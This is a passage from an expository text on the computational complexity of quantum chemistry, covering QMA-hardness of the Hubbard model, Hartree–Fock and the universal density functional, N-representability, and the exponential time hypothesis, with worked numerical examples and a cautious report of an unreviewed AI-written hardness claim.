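Hopping does not lower the energy of the other spin states. If both electrons have the same spin, the Pauli principle forbids them to share a site. In the state (|↑,↓⟩ + |↓,↑⟩)/√2, the contributions of the different hops cancel. These three states, the triplet, keep energy 0, and the singlet lies about 4t²/U below them. This lowering of the singlet's energy by brief hops onto the same site is called superexchange.

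With t = 1 and U = 10 the exact energy is (10 − √116)/2 = −0.385, and the estimate is −0.4. The estimate improves quickly as U grows:

| U (with t = 1) | Exact energy of the singlet | Estimate −4t²/U | Probability of finding both electrons on one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.828 | −1 | 14.6% |
| 10 | −0.385 | −0.4 | 3.6% |
| 100 | −0.03998 | −0.04 | 0.04% |

But the interaction gets weaker as the spin description becomes more accurate. The singlet's energy is lowered by about 4% of U at U = 10 and by 0.04% at U = 100. A proof that needs an accurate spin description therefore has to use energy differences much smaller than the repulsion.

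The result is the antiferromagnetic Heisenberg interaction. Written with Pauli operators, it has singlet and triplet energies of −3 and +1, which differ by 4, so its strength is t²/U. Textbooks usually write it with spin operators, which are half the size of the Pauli operators, and the strength is then 4t²/U.

### Schuch and Verstraete's proof

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that finding the ground-state energy of the two-dimensional Hubbard model is QMA-complete if the magnetic field can vary in strength and direction from site to site. The hopping amplitude t and the repulsion U are the same everywhere, so only the field can encode the computation. Without the field, two instances could differ only in lattice size.

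Schuch and Verstraete start from a problem on a square grid of qubits, which Oliveira and Terhal had proved hard. Neighbouring qubits interact through terms λ A⊗B, where A and B are each X, Y or Z, and the strength λ can differ from pair to pair. Schuch and Verstraete have to reproduce all these interactions using only the Heisenberg interaction, at a single strength.

The proof uses a version of Oliveira and Terhal's gadget, in which two neighbours interact through a mediator. In this version, a strong magnetic field holds the mediator spin in its preferred direction, and turning it away from that direction takes energy Δ.

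Suppose the field makes the mediator point in the X–Y plane, at an angle φ from the X axis. The left neighbour interacts with it through g A⊗X and the right neighbour through g Y⊗B. Apart from terms that involve one neighbour alone, which Schuch and Verstraete cancel with small extra fields, the resulting energy is

(g²/Δ) sin(2φ) A⊗B

With g² = Δ, the interaction has strength sin(2φ), so the direction of the field sets the strength of the interaction. The strength is 1 at φ = 45°, ½ at 15°, and −1 at −45°, and it vanishes when the field points along the X or Y axis.

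This can be checked exactly when A and B each take the value +1 or −1. With φ = 45°, g = 100 and Δ = 10,000, and after the single-neighbour terms have cancelled, the energy is 0 if A and B are equal and −1.9996 if they differ. The desired interaction, AB − 1, gives 0 and −2.

Three more rounds of gadgets turn the remaining interactions into Heisenberg interactions. In the third round, for example, the mediator interacts with each neighbour through X⊗X + Y⊗Y and its field points along Y. X flips a spin that points along Y, but Y does not, so the mediator produces only an X⊗X interaction between its neighbours.

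*The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) gives the error of one gadget as roughly g³/Δ². The table below uses this formula, treated as exact, to estimate how large the fields become if the first interaction has strength 1 and each round is allowed an error of 0.01.

| Round | Interaction to reproduce | Interactions with the mediator | Direction of the field | Strength g | Field energy Δ |
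|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ A⊗B, any strength | fixed strength, two different operators | set by λ | 10² | 10⁴ |
| 2 | X⊗Y | X⊗X and Y⊗Y | halfway between X and Y | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | X⊗X | X⊗X + Y⊗Y | Y | 10¹⁴ | 10²² |
| 4 | X⊗X + Y⊗Y | X⊗X + Y⊗Y + Z⊗Z | Z | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁶ |

Each round has to reproduce the strong interactions of the previous round, so the required fields grow rapidly from round to round. But because there are always four rounds, the fields grow only polynomially with the system's size, as an efficient reduction requires.

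After the fourth round, the spins have equal Heisenberg interactions but occupy only part of a square grid. Schuch and Verstraete fill the missing sites with extra spins and freeze these with strong fields, which effectively removes them. They then use superexchange to convert the resulting full Heisenberg lattice in a magnetic field into a Hubbard model with one electron per site.

Schuch and Verstraete also show that the Hubbard model can arise from electrons in continuous space, with their ordinary Coulomb repulsion, in a suitable lattice potential. The theorem therefore covers real electrons, not just a simplified model. They are free to choose the electric potential and magnetic field to suit the proof.

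### What the magnetic instances look like

A hard instance from this proof is a sheet of regularly spaced sites, with one electron at each site and a magnetic field that can differ from site to site. Neighbouring atoms in a real crystal are a few ångströms apart, and no magnet can produce a field that points one way at one atom and another way at the next. The theorem includes the field's effect on spin but not on orbital motion. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete justify this by noting that the field acts on orbital motion through currents, which are negligible because the electrons are so strongly localised.

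The strength of the fields is another obstacle. Splitting the two spin states of an electron by 1 electronvolt takes a field of about 8,600 tesla, and the strongest steady laboratory magnets reach about 45 tesla. If the largest field in the table were that strong, the interaction that encodes the problem would have an energy of 10⁻⁴⁶ electronvolts.

Superexchange also requires a very large U/t. Schuch and Verstraete bound the error from neglected hopping processes by a multiple of N³t³/U² for N sites. This bound is smaller than the interaction t²/U only if U/t exceeds roughly N³, which is a million for 100 sites. Physicists usually model the copper-oxide superconductors with a U/t of about 8. With U = 10 electronvolts and U/t = 10⁶, the singlet would lie only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts below the triplet, about a billionth of chemical accuracy. Heat would disorder such spins above about half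 a microkelvin.

These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. A better construction might need only much weaker fields and a smaller U/t. The theorem doesn't cover realistic values, so it leaves open whether the problem is easy there.

### Hiding the problem in the orbitals

Chemists rarely apply magnetic fields to the molecules they model, and never a different one at each atom. O'Gorman, Irani, Fefferman and Whitfield removed the need for such fields in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*. They replaced Schuch and Verstraete's chain of gadgets with the result that the antiferromagnetic Heisenberg model is QMA-complete without any field if the interaction strengths can be chosen freely.

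Superexchange can produce any of these strengths. If sites i and j have their own hopping amplitude tᵢⱼ, the singlet on this pair of sites lies 4tᵢⱼ²/U below the triplet. With U = 10,000, for example, amplitudes of 50 and 150 give strengths of 1 and 9. The strengths are always positive because tᵢⱼ is squared, so this method can make only antiferromagnets. The antiferromagnetic case is itself hard, so finding the ground-state energy of a Hubbard model with freely chosen hopping amplitudes is QMA-hard even without a magnetic field.

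The next step is to produce these amplitudes with real electrons. In a finite basis of orbitals φ₁, φ₂, … the Hamiltonian becomes a list of numbers, each an integral over the orbitals. If there is no external potential, hopping comes from the kinetic energy alone:

tᵢⱼ = ½ ∫ φᵢ(r) ∇²φⱼ(r) dr

The repulsion between two electrons in the same orbital is

U = ∫∫ φᵢ(r)² φᵢ(r′)² / |r − r′| dr dr′

Both numbers depend only on the shapes of the orbitals. O'Gorman and colleagues build orbitals from Gaussian functions so that the integrals reproduce a Hubbard model with the required amplitudes. An instance of the problem is thus a list of orbitals and a number of electrons. The problem is also in QMA, because a finite basis needs only a finite number of qubits, so it is QMA-complete.

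The basis matters much more here than in ordinary chemistry. Chemists use a basis to approximate electrons that are bound to nuclei, and they enlarge it to get closer to the true energy. The hard instances have no nuclei, so only the restriction to the orbitals in the basis holds the electrons together. If one kept adding orbitals, the electrons would spread out and their lowest energy would fall towards zero. The hardness of these instances therefore depends on keeping the basis fixed.

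An electron in a round Gaussian orbital, proportional to exp(−αr²), has a kinetic energy of 3α/2 hartree, and two electrons in the orbital repel each other with an energy of 2√(α/π) hartree, so both energies grow as the orbital shrinks. A repulsion of 1 hartree requires α ≈ 0.79, which gives an orbital about the size of a hydrogen atom. To reach 100 hartree, α must be about 7,900, and the kinetic energy of each electron is then nearly 12,000 hartree, more than twice the binding energy of the innermost electrons in uranium. This kinetic energy does not affect a hardness proof if all the orbitals have the same kinetic energy and the number of electrons is fixed, because it then adds the same constant to every state.

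A related theorem in *Optimizing fermionic Hamiltonians with classical interactions* (2025) also involves extreme energies. It states that finding the ground-state energy of n particles with hopping and a repulsion u to precision n^(−q) is QMA-hard whenever u is at least n^(14+3p+2q), for certain constants p > q > 0. For ten particles, the theorem therefore applies only when u exceeds 10¹⁴. If all energies are scaled so that the repulsion is 1 hartree, the precision needed is finer than 10⁻¹⁴ hartree, more than a hundred billion times stricter than chemical accuracy.

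The same paper removes the assumption that the number of particles is fixed in advance. It adds a chemical potential, which lowers the energy by a fixed amount for each particle present. Repulsion gives states with more than n particles a higher energy, and the chemical potential does the same for states with fewer than n, so the ground state has exactly n. Chemists don't need this term because the charge of a molecule already determines how many electrons it has.

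### Finding the best single determinant

Schuch and Verstraete also proved that the Hartree–Fock problem, finding the lowest energy of a single Slater determinant, is NP-complete. The formal question is whether this energy lies below a or above b. The problem is in NP because a determinant can be described by a short list of how each occupied orbital is built from the basis functions, and an ordinary computer can efficiently calculate the energy from that list. The problem remains in NP even if the gap between a and b is exponentially small.

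The hardness comes from a classical problem about magnets, the Ising spin glass. Each spin Sᵢ is +1 or −1, and each neighbouring pair has an energy JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where Jᵢⱼ is −1, 0 or 1. The problem is to find the lowest total energy when the pairs cannot all have their lowest energy at once. For example, take a ring of four spins in which three pairs have lower energy when their spins are equal and the fourth when its spins are opposite. Satisfying every pair would give an energy of −4, but the lowest possible is −2. Finding the lowest energy is easy for a ring or a flat grid, but Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that it is NP-hard for three-dimensional lattices. The problem is already NP-hard for two layers of a square grid, which is the case Schuch and Verstraete use.

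The reduction represents each spin with two orbitals and one electron. The spin is +1 if the electron is in the first orbital and −1 if it is in the second. A large repulsion between electrons in the same pair of orbitals ensures that each pair holds exactly one electron. Sᵢ is the number of electrons in the first orbital minus the number in the second, so JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ becomes a repulsion or attraction between electrons in particular orbitals.

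In these instances the best determinant is also the exact ground state, because every term in the energy depends only on which orbitals are occupied, so the correlation energy is zero. A chemist would normally expect Hartree–Fock to work perfectly on such a system, and the only difficulty is searching through a huge number of possible arrangements. The hardness of Hartree–Fock is therefore separate from the strong correlation that makes some molecules difficult.

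Schuch and Verstraete choose the interactions between orbitals freely, and in their spin glass some pairs of electrons attract each other, whereas real electrons always repel. O'Gorman and colleagues prove that the Hartree–Fock problem is still NP-complete when the interactions come from the Coulomb repulsion between electrons. As in their main theorem, the person setting the problem chooses the orbitals.

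### Ordinary nuclei

Neither proof covers a molecule as chemists understand it, a set of nuclei surrounded by electrons whose wavefunction can take any form. Schuch and Verstraete's proof lets the electrons move in continuous space but requires a magnetic field and a specially designed electric potential. Nuclei can't produce an arbitrary potential, because each contributes a term −Z/|r − R|, where Z is a whole number and R is the position of the nucleus. The proof by O'Gorman and colleagues needs no external field but restricts the electrons to a set of artificial orbitals.

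Their paper settled whether the problem is hard in a fixed basis, a question Whitfield and co-authors had raised earlier. It lists two cases as open, the problem in continuous space and the problem in which nuclei are the only source of an external field.

In 2026 OpenAI claimed to have closed this gap. Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, cite an OpenAI manuscript dated 24 September 2026, "QMA-hardness of continuum Coulomb energy with unit nuclear charges". They write that it "has recently claimed to prove" that the ground-state energy problem is QMA-hard for arbitrary arrangements of nuclei, with no finite basis. Their paper is about an algorithm for a restricted class of molecules, so they report the claim in one sentence and do not assess the proof, describe its construction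 or state the precision at which the problem is supposed to be hard.

The manuscript carries the label of a collection that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the collection initially contained 722 AI-written manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. None had been peer reviewed, and OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs marked their review status as "unchecked". Xie examined 38 of the groups in detail, but the result on Coulomb energy was not among them.

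Some of the manuscripts include a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have one. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after a sign error came to light in a proof, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A sign error could invalidate a hardness proof, since it can turn a repulsion into an attraction. Until specialists have checked the manuscript, or a computer has checked a formal version of it, the hardness of ordinary molecules remains an unconfirmed claim.

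The title refers to nuclei with unit charge, which are hydrogen nuclei, so if the result is correct, even clusters of hydrogen atoms can be hard. Since all the nuclei are the same, the computation must be encoded in their positions and perhaps in the number of electrons. The title claims hardness but not completeness, which would also require showing that a quantum computer can check the energy of electrons in continuous space with a manageable number of qubits.

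The positions of nuclei alone can control an interaction between spins. For two hydrogen atoms, moving the nuclei can change the strength of the interaction by more than thirteen powers of ten. At the bond length of the hydrogen molecule, 1.4 bohr (0.74 ångström), the triplet lies about 0.39 hartree above the singlet. This difference shrinks rapidly as the atoms move apart. The standard formula for large distances, 1.64 R^(5/2) e^(−2R) hartree with R in bohr, gives about 10⁻⁶ hartree at 10 bohr and 10⁻¹⁴ hartree at 20 bohr.

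A proof could in principle place hydrogen atoms so that the distances between them set the interaction strengths of a hard Heisenberg model. It would have to choose many strengths independently while keeping all unwanted interactions weaker than the ones it needs. It would also have to control every other effect that depends on distance, such as the weak attraction between any two atoms, which at 10 bohr is already larger than the energy difference between the singlet and the triplet. It is unclear from the title of OpenAI's manuscript whether it takes this route.

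Any such arrangement would be far from a stable molecule. In most stable molecules, electrons pair up in shared orbitals, and separating a pair takes a lot of energy. In the hard instances of Schuch and Verstraete and of O'Gorman and colleagues, each site instead has one unpaired electron that interacts only weakly with its neighbours. Chemists call such systems strongly correlated, and according to Leimkuhler and colleagues they make up only a small fraction of molecules at their equilibrium geometries.

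The formal problem also fixes the nuclei at the positions given in the instance, even when unbalanced forces would make real nuclei move. For example, many hydrogen nuclei released from a carefully designed arrangement, with one electron each, would pair up into ordinary hydrogen molecules, whose energy chemists can calculate to high accuracy.

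## Hardness proofs for the universal density functional

Most calculations on molecules and materials use density functional theory, which works with the electron density n(r) instead of the many-electron state. The density is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. In principle, it determines the exact energy through a single functional that is the same for every molecule. A functional takes a function as input and returns a number. Schuch and Verstraete proved that computing this functional precisely for every density is QMA-hard.

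### From the density to the energy

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that two potentials cannot have the same ground-state density unless they differ only by a constant. Wagner, Stoudenmire and colleagues (2013), in *Guaranteed convergence of the Kohn-Sham equations*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose that the potential v has the ground-state density n and the potential v′ has the ground-state density n′. Let F[n] be the kinetic plus repulsion energy of the ground state with density n. Each ground state has the lowest energy in its own potential, so

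F[n] + ∫ v n < F[n′] + ∫ v n′

F[n′] + ∫ v′ n′ < F[n] + ∫ v′ n

Adding the two lines cancels every F and leaves

∫ (v′ − v)(n′ − n) < 0

If n and n′ were the same, the left side would be zero and the inequality would be false. The density therefore determines the potential, and with it the whole Hamiltonian.

For a molecule, one can write down the Hamiltonian directly from the density, but one still has to solve it. The density has a sharp peak at each nucleus, and the steepness of the peak gives the charge of the nucleus. The integral of the density is the number of electrons.

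Mel Levy and Elliott Lieb extended F to densities that are not the ground-state density of any potential. Wagner, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Kohn-Sham calculations with the exact functional*, use their definition, known as the constrained search:

F[n] = min ⟨Ψ|T + W|Ψ⟩, over all N-electron states Ψ with density n

The ground-state energy in a potential v is then

E = min { F[n] + ∫ n(r) v(r) dr }, over all densities n

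This two-stage search gives the same result as a single search through all states, just as a traveller can find the cheapest flight by taking each airline's cheapest ticket and comparing those tickets.

F does not depend on the nuclei, so the same F applies to every molecule. The density is also much smaller than the wavefunction, needing only 1,000 entries on the grid where water's wavefunction needs 10³⁰. With a fast way to compute F, a chemist could find the energy of any molecule by varying a function of three coordinates. But the definition of F still involves a search through many-electron states. According to Wagner and colleagues, the only known way to calculate F exactly uses a wavefunction, or a mixture of wavefunctions if several states share the lowest energy.

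### Two electrons on two sites

The two-site Hubbard model is small enough to work out F by hand. The density consists of two numbers, n₁ and n₂, which add up to 2. Let x = (n₁ − n₂)/2, and let D be the probability that both electrons are on the same site. For a singlet, the probability that both are on site 1 is (D + x)/2, and the probability that both are on site 2 is (D − x)/2. The hopping energy is lowest when all the amplitudes have the same sign, which gives

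F = min { U D − 2√2 t √(1 − D) √(D + √(D² − x²)) }, over D from |x| to 1

The first term is the repulsion and the second is the hopping energy. The table uses t = 1 and U = 10. The last two columns add the potential energy when the potential at site 1 is 4 or 10 units lower than at site 2, with zero set midway between the two values.

| n₁ | n₂ | F | Total energy, site 1 lower by 4 | Total energy, site 1 lower by 10 |
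|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.385 | −0.385 | −0.385 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.198 | 0.198 | −1.302 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.540 | 1.540 | −1.460 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 6.255 | 3.255 | −1.245 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Solving the Hamiltonian directly gives a ground-state energy of −0.449 at n₁ = 1.04 for the shallower potential and −1.462 at n₁ = 1.48 for the deeper one. Both minima lie close to the lowest entry in their column. The F column is the same for both potentials and would be the same for any other.

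F also rises by more with each row, so it is convex. Adding a potential energy keeps it convex, because that energy is linear in the density. A program that always moves downhill will therefore reach the true minimum.

Evaluating F becomes difficult as the system grows. For 100 sites and 100 electrons, the density is a list of 100 numbers, but the search inside F involves C(200,100), or about 9 × 10⁵⁸, arrangements of the electrons.

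### Solving hard instances with a fast functional

Schuch and Verstraete assume a subroutine that computes the universal functional F quickly, and use it to solve the Hubbard instances they had proved hard, in which the magnetic field varies from site to site.

1. Take an instance with N sites. Schuch and Verstraete know which potential produces it from electrons in continuous space, and they know the shape of the orbital at each site. Four numbers per site therefore specify the density. One is the number of electrons, and the other three are the components of their spin.
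2. Write the energy as F plus the potential energy. The potential energy is a weighted sum of the 4N numbers, with the electric and magnetic fields as the weights.
3. Check that F is convex. This holds if the search in the definition of F includes mixtures of states. Suppose that one state gives the density n and another gives n′. Preparing one or the other on the toss of a coin gives the average density with the average energy, so F at the midpoint is at most the average of F[n] and F[n′].
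4. Find the minimum with the ellipsoid method. It starts with an ellipsoid that contains the minimum and estimates the slope of the energy at the centre from nearby values of F. It then discards the half where the energy must be higher and encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid.
5. Read off the minimum. It is the ground-state energy of the instance, which answers the QMA problem that the magnetic field encodes.

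A rough count shows that step 4 is feasible. In d dimensions, the textbook version of the method shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))) in each round. With 100 sites, d is 400, and narrowing the ellipsoid a thousandfold in every direction takes about 2.2 million rounds. Each round uses 401 values of F, so the total is about 900 million calls. The number of calls grows polynomially, roughly as the cube of the number of sites.

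If each call also took polynomial time, an ordinary computer could solve every problem in QMA efficiently. Computing F is therefore QMA-hard when the permitted error shrinks as an inverse polynomial in the number of electrons. Whitfield and colleagues explain that the theorem cannot fix the error at, say, 0.1 units of energy, because multiplying the Hamiltonian by 100, running the same method and dividing the answer by 100 would reduce the error to 0.001. An error is meaningful only relative to the energies in the problem, which grow with the system. Chemical accuracy is about one part in 48,000 of the total energy of a water molecule, but one part in 48 million for a thousand water molecules. Schuch and Verstraete add that much lower accuracy, such as a constant error, is typically enough in practice, and their theorem does not cover that case.

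If F is defined by minimizing over pure states only, it is not convex, and the downhill search can stop at a local minimum above the ground-state energy. A fast algorithm for F would still imply that QMA equals NP, which Schuch and Verstraete consider very unlikely. A prover could supply the ground-state density as evidence that the energy is low, and a classical computer could check it by adding F to the potential energy.

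Their proof uses a magnetic field, which acts on the spin, so their F takes the spin as well as the density. The result therefore doesn't cover a functional of n(r) alone, which handles only electric potentials. Whether that case is hard in continuous space was still open in 2021. If OpenAI's claim about hydrogen nuclei is correct, the same argument probably extends to this functional, although someone would still have to show that a manageable number of parameters can describe the densities.

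### One call or many

Schuch and Verstraete's proof is a Turing reduction, which solves one problem by calling a solver for another up to polynomially many times. Multiplying with a calculator's squaring key works this way, because each product needs two squares. A Karp reduction is stricter because it must convert each instance of the first problem into a single instance of the second with the same answer. Whitfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with heat capacities. For an ideal gas, the heat capacity at constant pressure equals the one at constant volume plus a known constant, so a Karp reduction can turn a question about one into a single question about the other. Estimating a heat capacity from internal energy is a Turing reduction, because it requires measuring the energy at two temperatures.

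Kitaev's proof is a Karp reduction because it maps each circuit to one Hamiltonian. A Karp reduction for F would map each instance of a QMA problem to a density at which the value of F determines the answer. Schuch and Verstraete's proof is a Turing reduction and produces no such density. The difficulty could be spread over all the densities that the ellipsoid method visits, most of which are not the instance's ground-state density. A fast algorithm for F would have the same consequence under either kind of reduction, but the Turing reduction leaves unclear which densities are hard.

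### Tables of electron pairs

Chemists have also tried to avoid the wavefunction by using the two-electron density matrix, a table that describes the joint state of any two of the electrons. Because electrons repel one another in pairs, the energy is a known weighted sum of the table's entries. With 100 spin orbitals (orbitals with a definite spin), the table has 4,950 rows and 4,950 columns, however many electrons there are. *Hartree--Fock Theory, Lieb's Variational Principle, and their Generalizations* (2022) traces the idea to Coleman, who followed up a remark by Coulson.

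However, many tables do not describe any real state. In the antiferromagnetic triangle of spins, for example, a program that checked each pair separately would accept three singlets and report an energy of −9 instead of the true −3. Deciding whether a given table comes from some N-electron state is called the N-representability problem.

Liu, Christandl and Verstraete, in *N-representability is QMA-complete*, proved that this problem is as hard as finding ground-state energies. Their version promises that either some N-electron state has exactly the given table, or the table of every such state differs from it by at least β ≥ 1/poly(N). To prove hardness, they encode each qubit as one electron that can be in either of two orbitals and suppose that a fast test for valid tables exists. The valid tables form a convex set, because mixing two states mixes their tables, so the ellipsoid method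 can find the lowest energy with polynomially many tests. This is also a Turing reduction. To show that the problem is in QMA, they let the prover send many copies of the N-electron state, and the verifier measures them and compares the results with the table.

The same question is easy for tables that describe one electron at a time. Such a table is valid if its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to N, since no spin orbital can hold more than one electron. Liu and colleagues explain that the extreme cases are ground states of non-interacting electrons, which an ordinary computer can find easily.

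The two approaches thus run into the same difficulty at different points. In density functional theory it is easy to tell which densities are allowed but hard to compute the energy, and for two-electron tables the reverse is true. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* reports that Broadbent and Grilo found a Karp reduction for the corresponding qubit problem. In 2021 it was open whether their technique could be extended to electrons or to F.

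Chemists can still use conditions that every valid table must satisfy, even if some invalid tables satisfy them too. For example, the probability of finding two electrons in any given pair state can't be negative. Similar conditions apply to pairs of holes (empty orbitals) and to an electron paired with a hole. These are the P, Q and G conditions. A computer can efficiently minimise the energy subject to them. The result is never above the true energy in the basis, because the minimisation covers all the valid tables and some invalid ones. A trial wavefunction gives an energy never below the true one, so the two methods together bracket the true energy.

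In *Spurious zero-dispersion continua in full (2,q)-positivity*, Nakata (2026) reviews how well this works. Zhao and co-workers added two stronger conditions, T₁ and T₂, which come from three-particle operators. But in 2006 Nakata and co-workers found simple Hamiltonians for which all five conditions together give drastically wrong results, even though the exact state can be a single determinant. Li, Liebenthal and DePrince still found substantial errors for two- and three-dimensional clusters of hydrogen atoms with the complete set of three-particle conditions.

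Nakata's own result concerns an operator that counts the electrons in one half of 2N spin orbitals. The count is always a whole number, but with five electrons the complete three-particle conditions allow a table in which it is exactly 2.5, with no spread. Excluding all such tables requires conditions on at least (N + 2)/2 particles at once, or 51 particles for 100 electrons. Nakata notes that this obstruction is not quantum and that a few simple inequalities for pairs of electrons would remove it. The failure therefore comes from the particular list of conditions and does not show that the counting problem is hard.

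### Running the exact functional

In practice chemists use a scheme that Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham introduced in 1965. They replace the real electrons with imaginary ones that have the same density but do not repel one another, and they split F into three parts:

F[n] = T_s[n] + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

T_s is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons. E_H is the repulsion of the density with itself, treated as a static cloud of charge. E_xc, the exchange–correlation energy, is the rest of F. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for machine learning in quantum chemistry, notes that the other parts can be computed efficiently, so the hardness of F must lie in E_xc. Everyday programs use an approximate formula for E_xc that is quick to compute. Whitfield and colleagues show that even with such a formula, finding the lowest-energy solution is NP-complete in the worst case, as it is for Hartree–Fock.

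Wagner and colleagues ran the scheme with the exact E_xc for model atoms in one dimension. Electrons a distance u apart repel with the softened energy 1/√(u² + 1), because the ordinary Coulomb law is too singular on a line. The calculation starts from a trial density and repeatedly improves it, and each improvement requires E_xc for the current density. To find it, they guess a potential, solve the full interacting problem and adjust the potential until the resulting density matches the current one, which gives F. They do the same for the imaginary electrons to get T_s, then subtract T_s and E_H from F. For one arbitrary density of four electrons, they obtained F = 3.07 hartree, made up of T_s = 0.843, E_H = 3.628 and E_xc = −1.397.

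Matching a density typically took about 20 corrections to the potential, each based on a new trial solution. For four hydrogen atoms spaced 3 bohr apart, the calculation converged in 13 steps. At that rate, the total would be about 260 solutions of the interacting problem, although one solution in the true potential would have given the energy directly.

Approximate functionals often fail when electrons are strongly correlated, and it was unclear whether the Kohn–Sham scheme itself might also break down. Wagner and colleagues proved that with the exact functional, the scheme always converges to the true ground-state density if each step mixes in a small enough fraction of the new density. For a hydrogen molecule at its normal bond length, starting from a bad guess with both electrons on one atom, a fraction of about 0.5 worked. With the atoms 3 bohr apart, the fraction had to be below about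 0.2, and at 5 bohr even 0.01 was too large. Strong correlation therefore slows convergence even with the exact functional.

An exact functional also does not directly give every property. In *One-dimensional Continuum Electronic Structure with the Density Matrix Renormalization Group*, Stoudenmire, Wagner and colleagues (2011) found an insulator whose Kohn–Sham system, made of fictitious non-interacting electrons with exactly the same density, behaves like a metal.

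These calculations were possible because the density matrix renormalization group already solves the interacting problem very efficiently in one dimension. Baker and Chen (2026), in *Methods of density functional theory in one dimension*, warn that one-dimensional systems do not always represent three-dimensional ones. They expect the constrained search to be intractable for generic problems on both classical and quantum computers.

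### Functionals for some molecules

Unless QMA equals P, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that gives F to polynomial accuracy for every density. It still allows a fast functional that works for organic molecules and fails on Schuch and Verstraete's lattices. Such a functional has to be accurate at the ground-state densities of those molecules, but it can be wrong at other densities as long as it is never so low there that the minimization ends at the wrong density.

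This applies equally to functionals learned from data. Baker and Chen caution that learned functionals often reproduce the average behaviour of their training data, and describe this as a subject of ongoing research. The accuracy of these functionals on new kinds of molecule therefore has to be measured, since the theorem does not determine it.

Even an enormous one-off training effort could not get around the theorem for all densities. If a network of polynomial size gave F accurately for every system of a given size, then such networks could solve all NP problems, with one network for each input size. Complexity theorists consider this nearly as implausible as P = NP. Training can avoid this limit only by covering fewer densities or accepting larger errors.

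This leaves the question of whether F remains hard to compute when the inputs are restricted to the ground-state densities of electrons in an electric potential. O'Gorman and his co-authors listed this as open in 2021, along with the same question for two-electron tables. It appears to still be open as of October 2026.

For such densities, computing F cannot be much harder than finding the energy. A molecule's nuclei, and hence the potential v, can be identified from its density, and once the energy E is known, F is E − ∫ n v. The open question is therefore whether knowing the density makes the energy easier to find.

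Knowing the density might help very little in the kind of system used in the hardness proofs. The symmetric two-site Hubbard model has a density of exactly one electron per site for any t and U, yet with t = 1 its energy is −0.385 for U = 10 and −0.828 for U = 4. Such a density shows where the sites are but almost nothing about how the spins are arranged. A proof based on this observation would have to show that, in large systems, the slight deviations from one electron per site do not reveal the answer.

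## What the hardness proofs assume and how fast costs grow

The hardness theorems for ground-state energies rule out a polynomial-time quantum solver only if BQP ≠ QMA, which nobody has proved. Even under that assumption, a solver whose running time grows faster than any polynomial can still be practical for a system of a hundred electrons.

### Is QMA larger than BQP?

Proving that BQP ≠ QMA would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which complexity theorists have tried and failed to prove for about fifty years. An ordinary computer with polynomial memory and unlimited time can solve any problem in QMA, so QMA lies inside PSPACE. BQP and QMA both lie between P and PSPACE, so if P and PSPACE were equal, BQP and QMA would be equal too.

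The best formal evidence that BQP ≠ QMA comes from oracles, which are black boxes that an algorithm can query but not inspect. Suppose an oracle accepts at most one string of n bits. In the 1990s Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) queries to find out whether such a string exists, or about 10¹⁵ queries for 100 bits. Grover's search algorithm achieves this bound. A prover who knows the string can convince a verifier with a single query, so BQP ≠ QMA when both have access to such oracles.

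But the answer depends on the box. With a box that solves any PSPACE problem instantly, BQP and QMA coincide, so a proof that works the same way with any box can't settle whether BQP equals QMA. Algorithms can also read a Hamiltonian's terms, whereas they can't look inside a box. Solvers for 3-SAT already save time by reading the conditions. The best established methods take about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, or 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables, whereas trying every setting takes about 10³⁰. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves out advantages that rely on a box nobody knows how to build efficiently.

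The other evidence is that people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, all of which are in QMA, since the 1970s and found none. This is good evidence, but it reflects only what human researchers have managed to find. In October 2026, AI models produced a claimed disproof of a related belief that had stood since 1999.

### Slower than polynomial, but by how much?

Some NP-hard problems can be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. Finding the lowest energy of an Ising spin glass on a flat grid takes polynomial time, but Barahona proved that it becomes NP-hard when a magnetic field also acts on the spins. A program can still work through the grid one spin at a time, storing the lowest energy found so far for each setting of the most recent row's worth of spins. A 10 × 10 grid needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, although the grid has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. For n spins in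 a square, the table has 2^√n entries, a number that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

Reductions can also produce a system much larger than the original problem. Oliveira and Terhal's layout turns a circuit with 100 qubits and 1,000 gates into roughly 300,000 qubits, before any gadgets are added. The circuit's witness has at most 100 qubits, and even if finding it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, that is only about 2 to the power n^0.37, where n is the number of qubits in the layout. Because a polynomial-time reduction can enlarge the system this way, a proof of QMA-hardness does not by itself show that the running time is exponential in the size of the system.

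### The exponential time hypothesis

Researchers usually add a stronger assumption to argue for exponential running times. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. The best proven running time is about 2^(0.386n) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms may lower the 0.386, but only down to some limit above zero.

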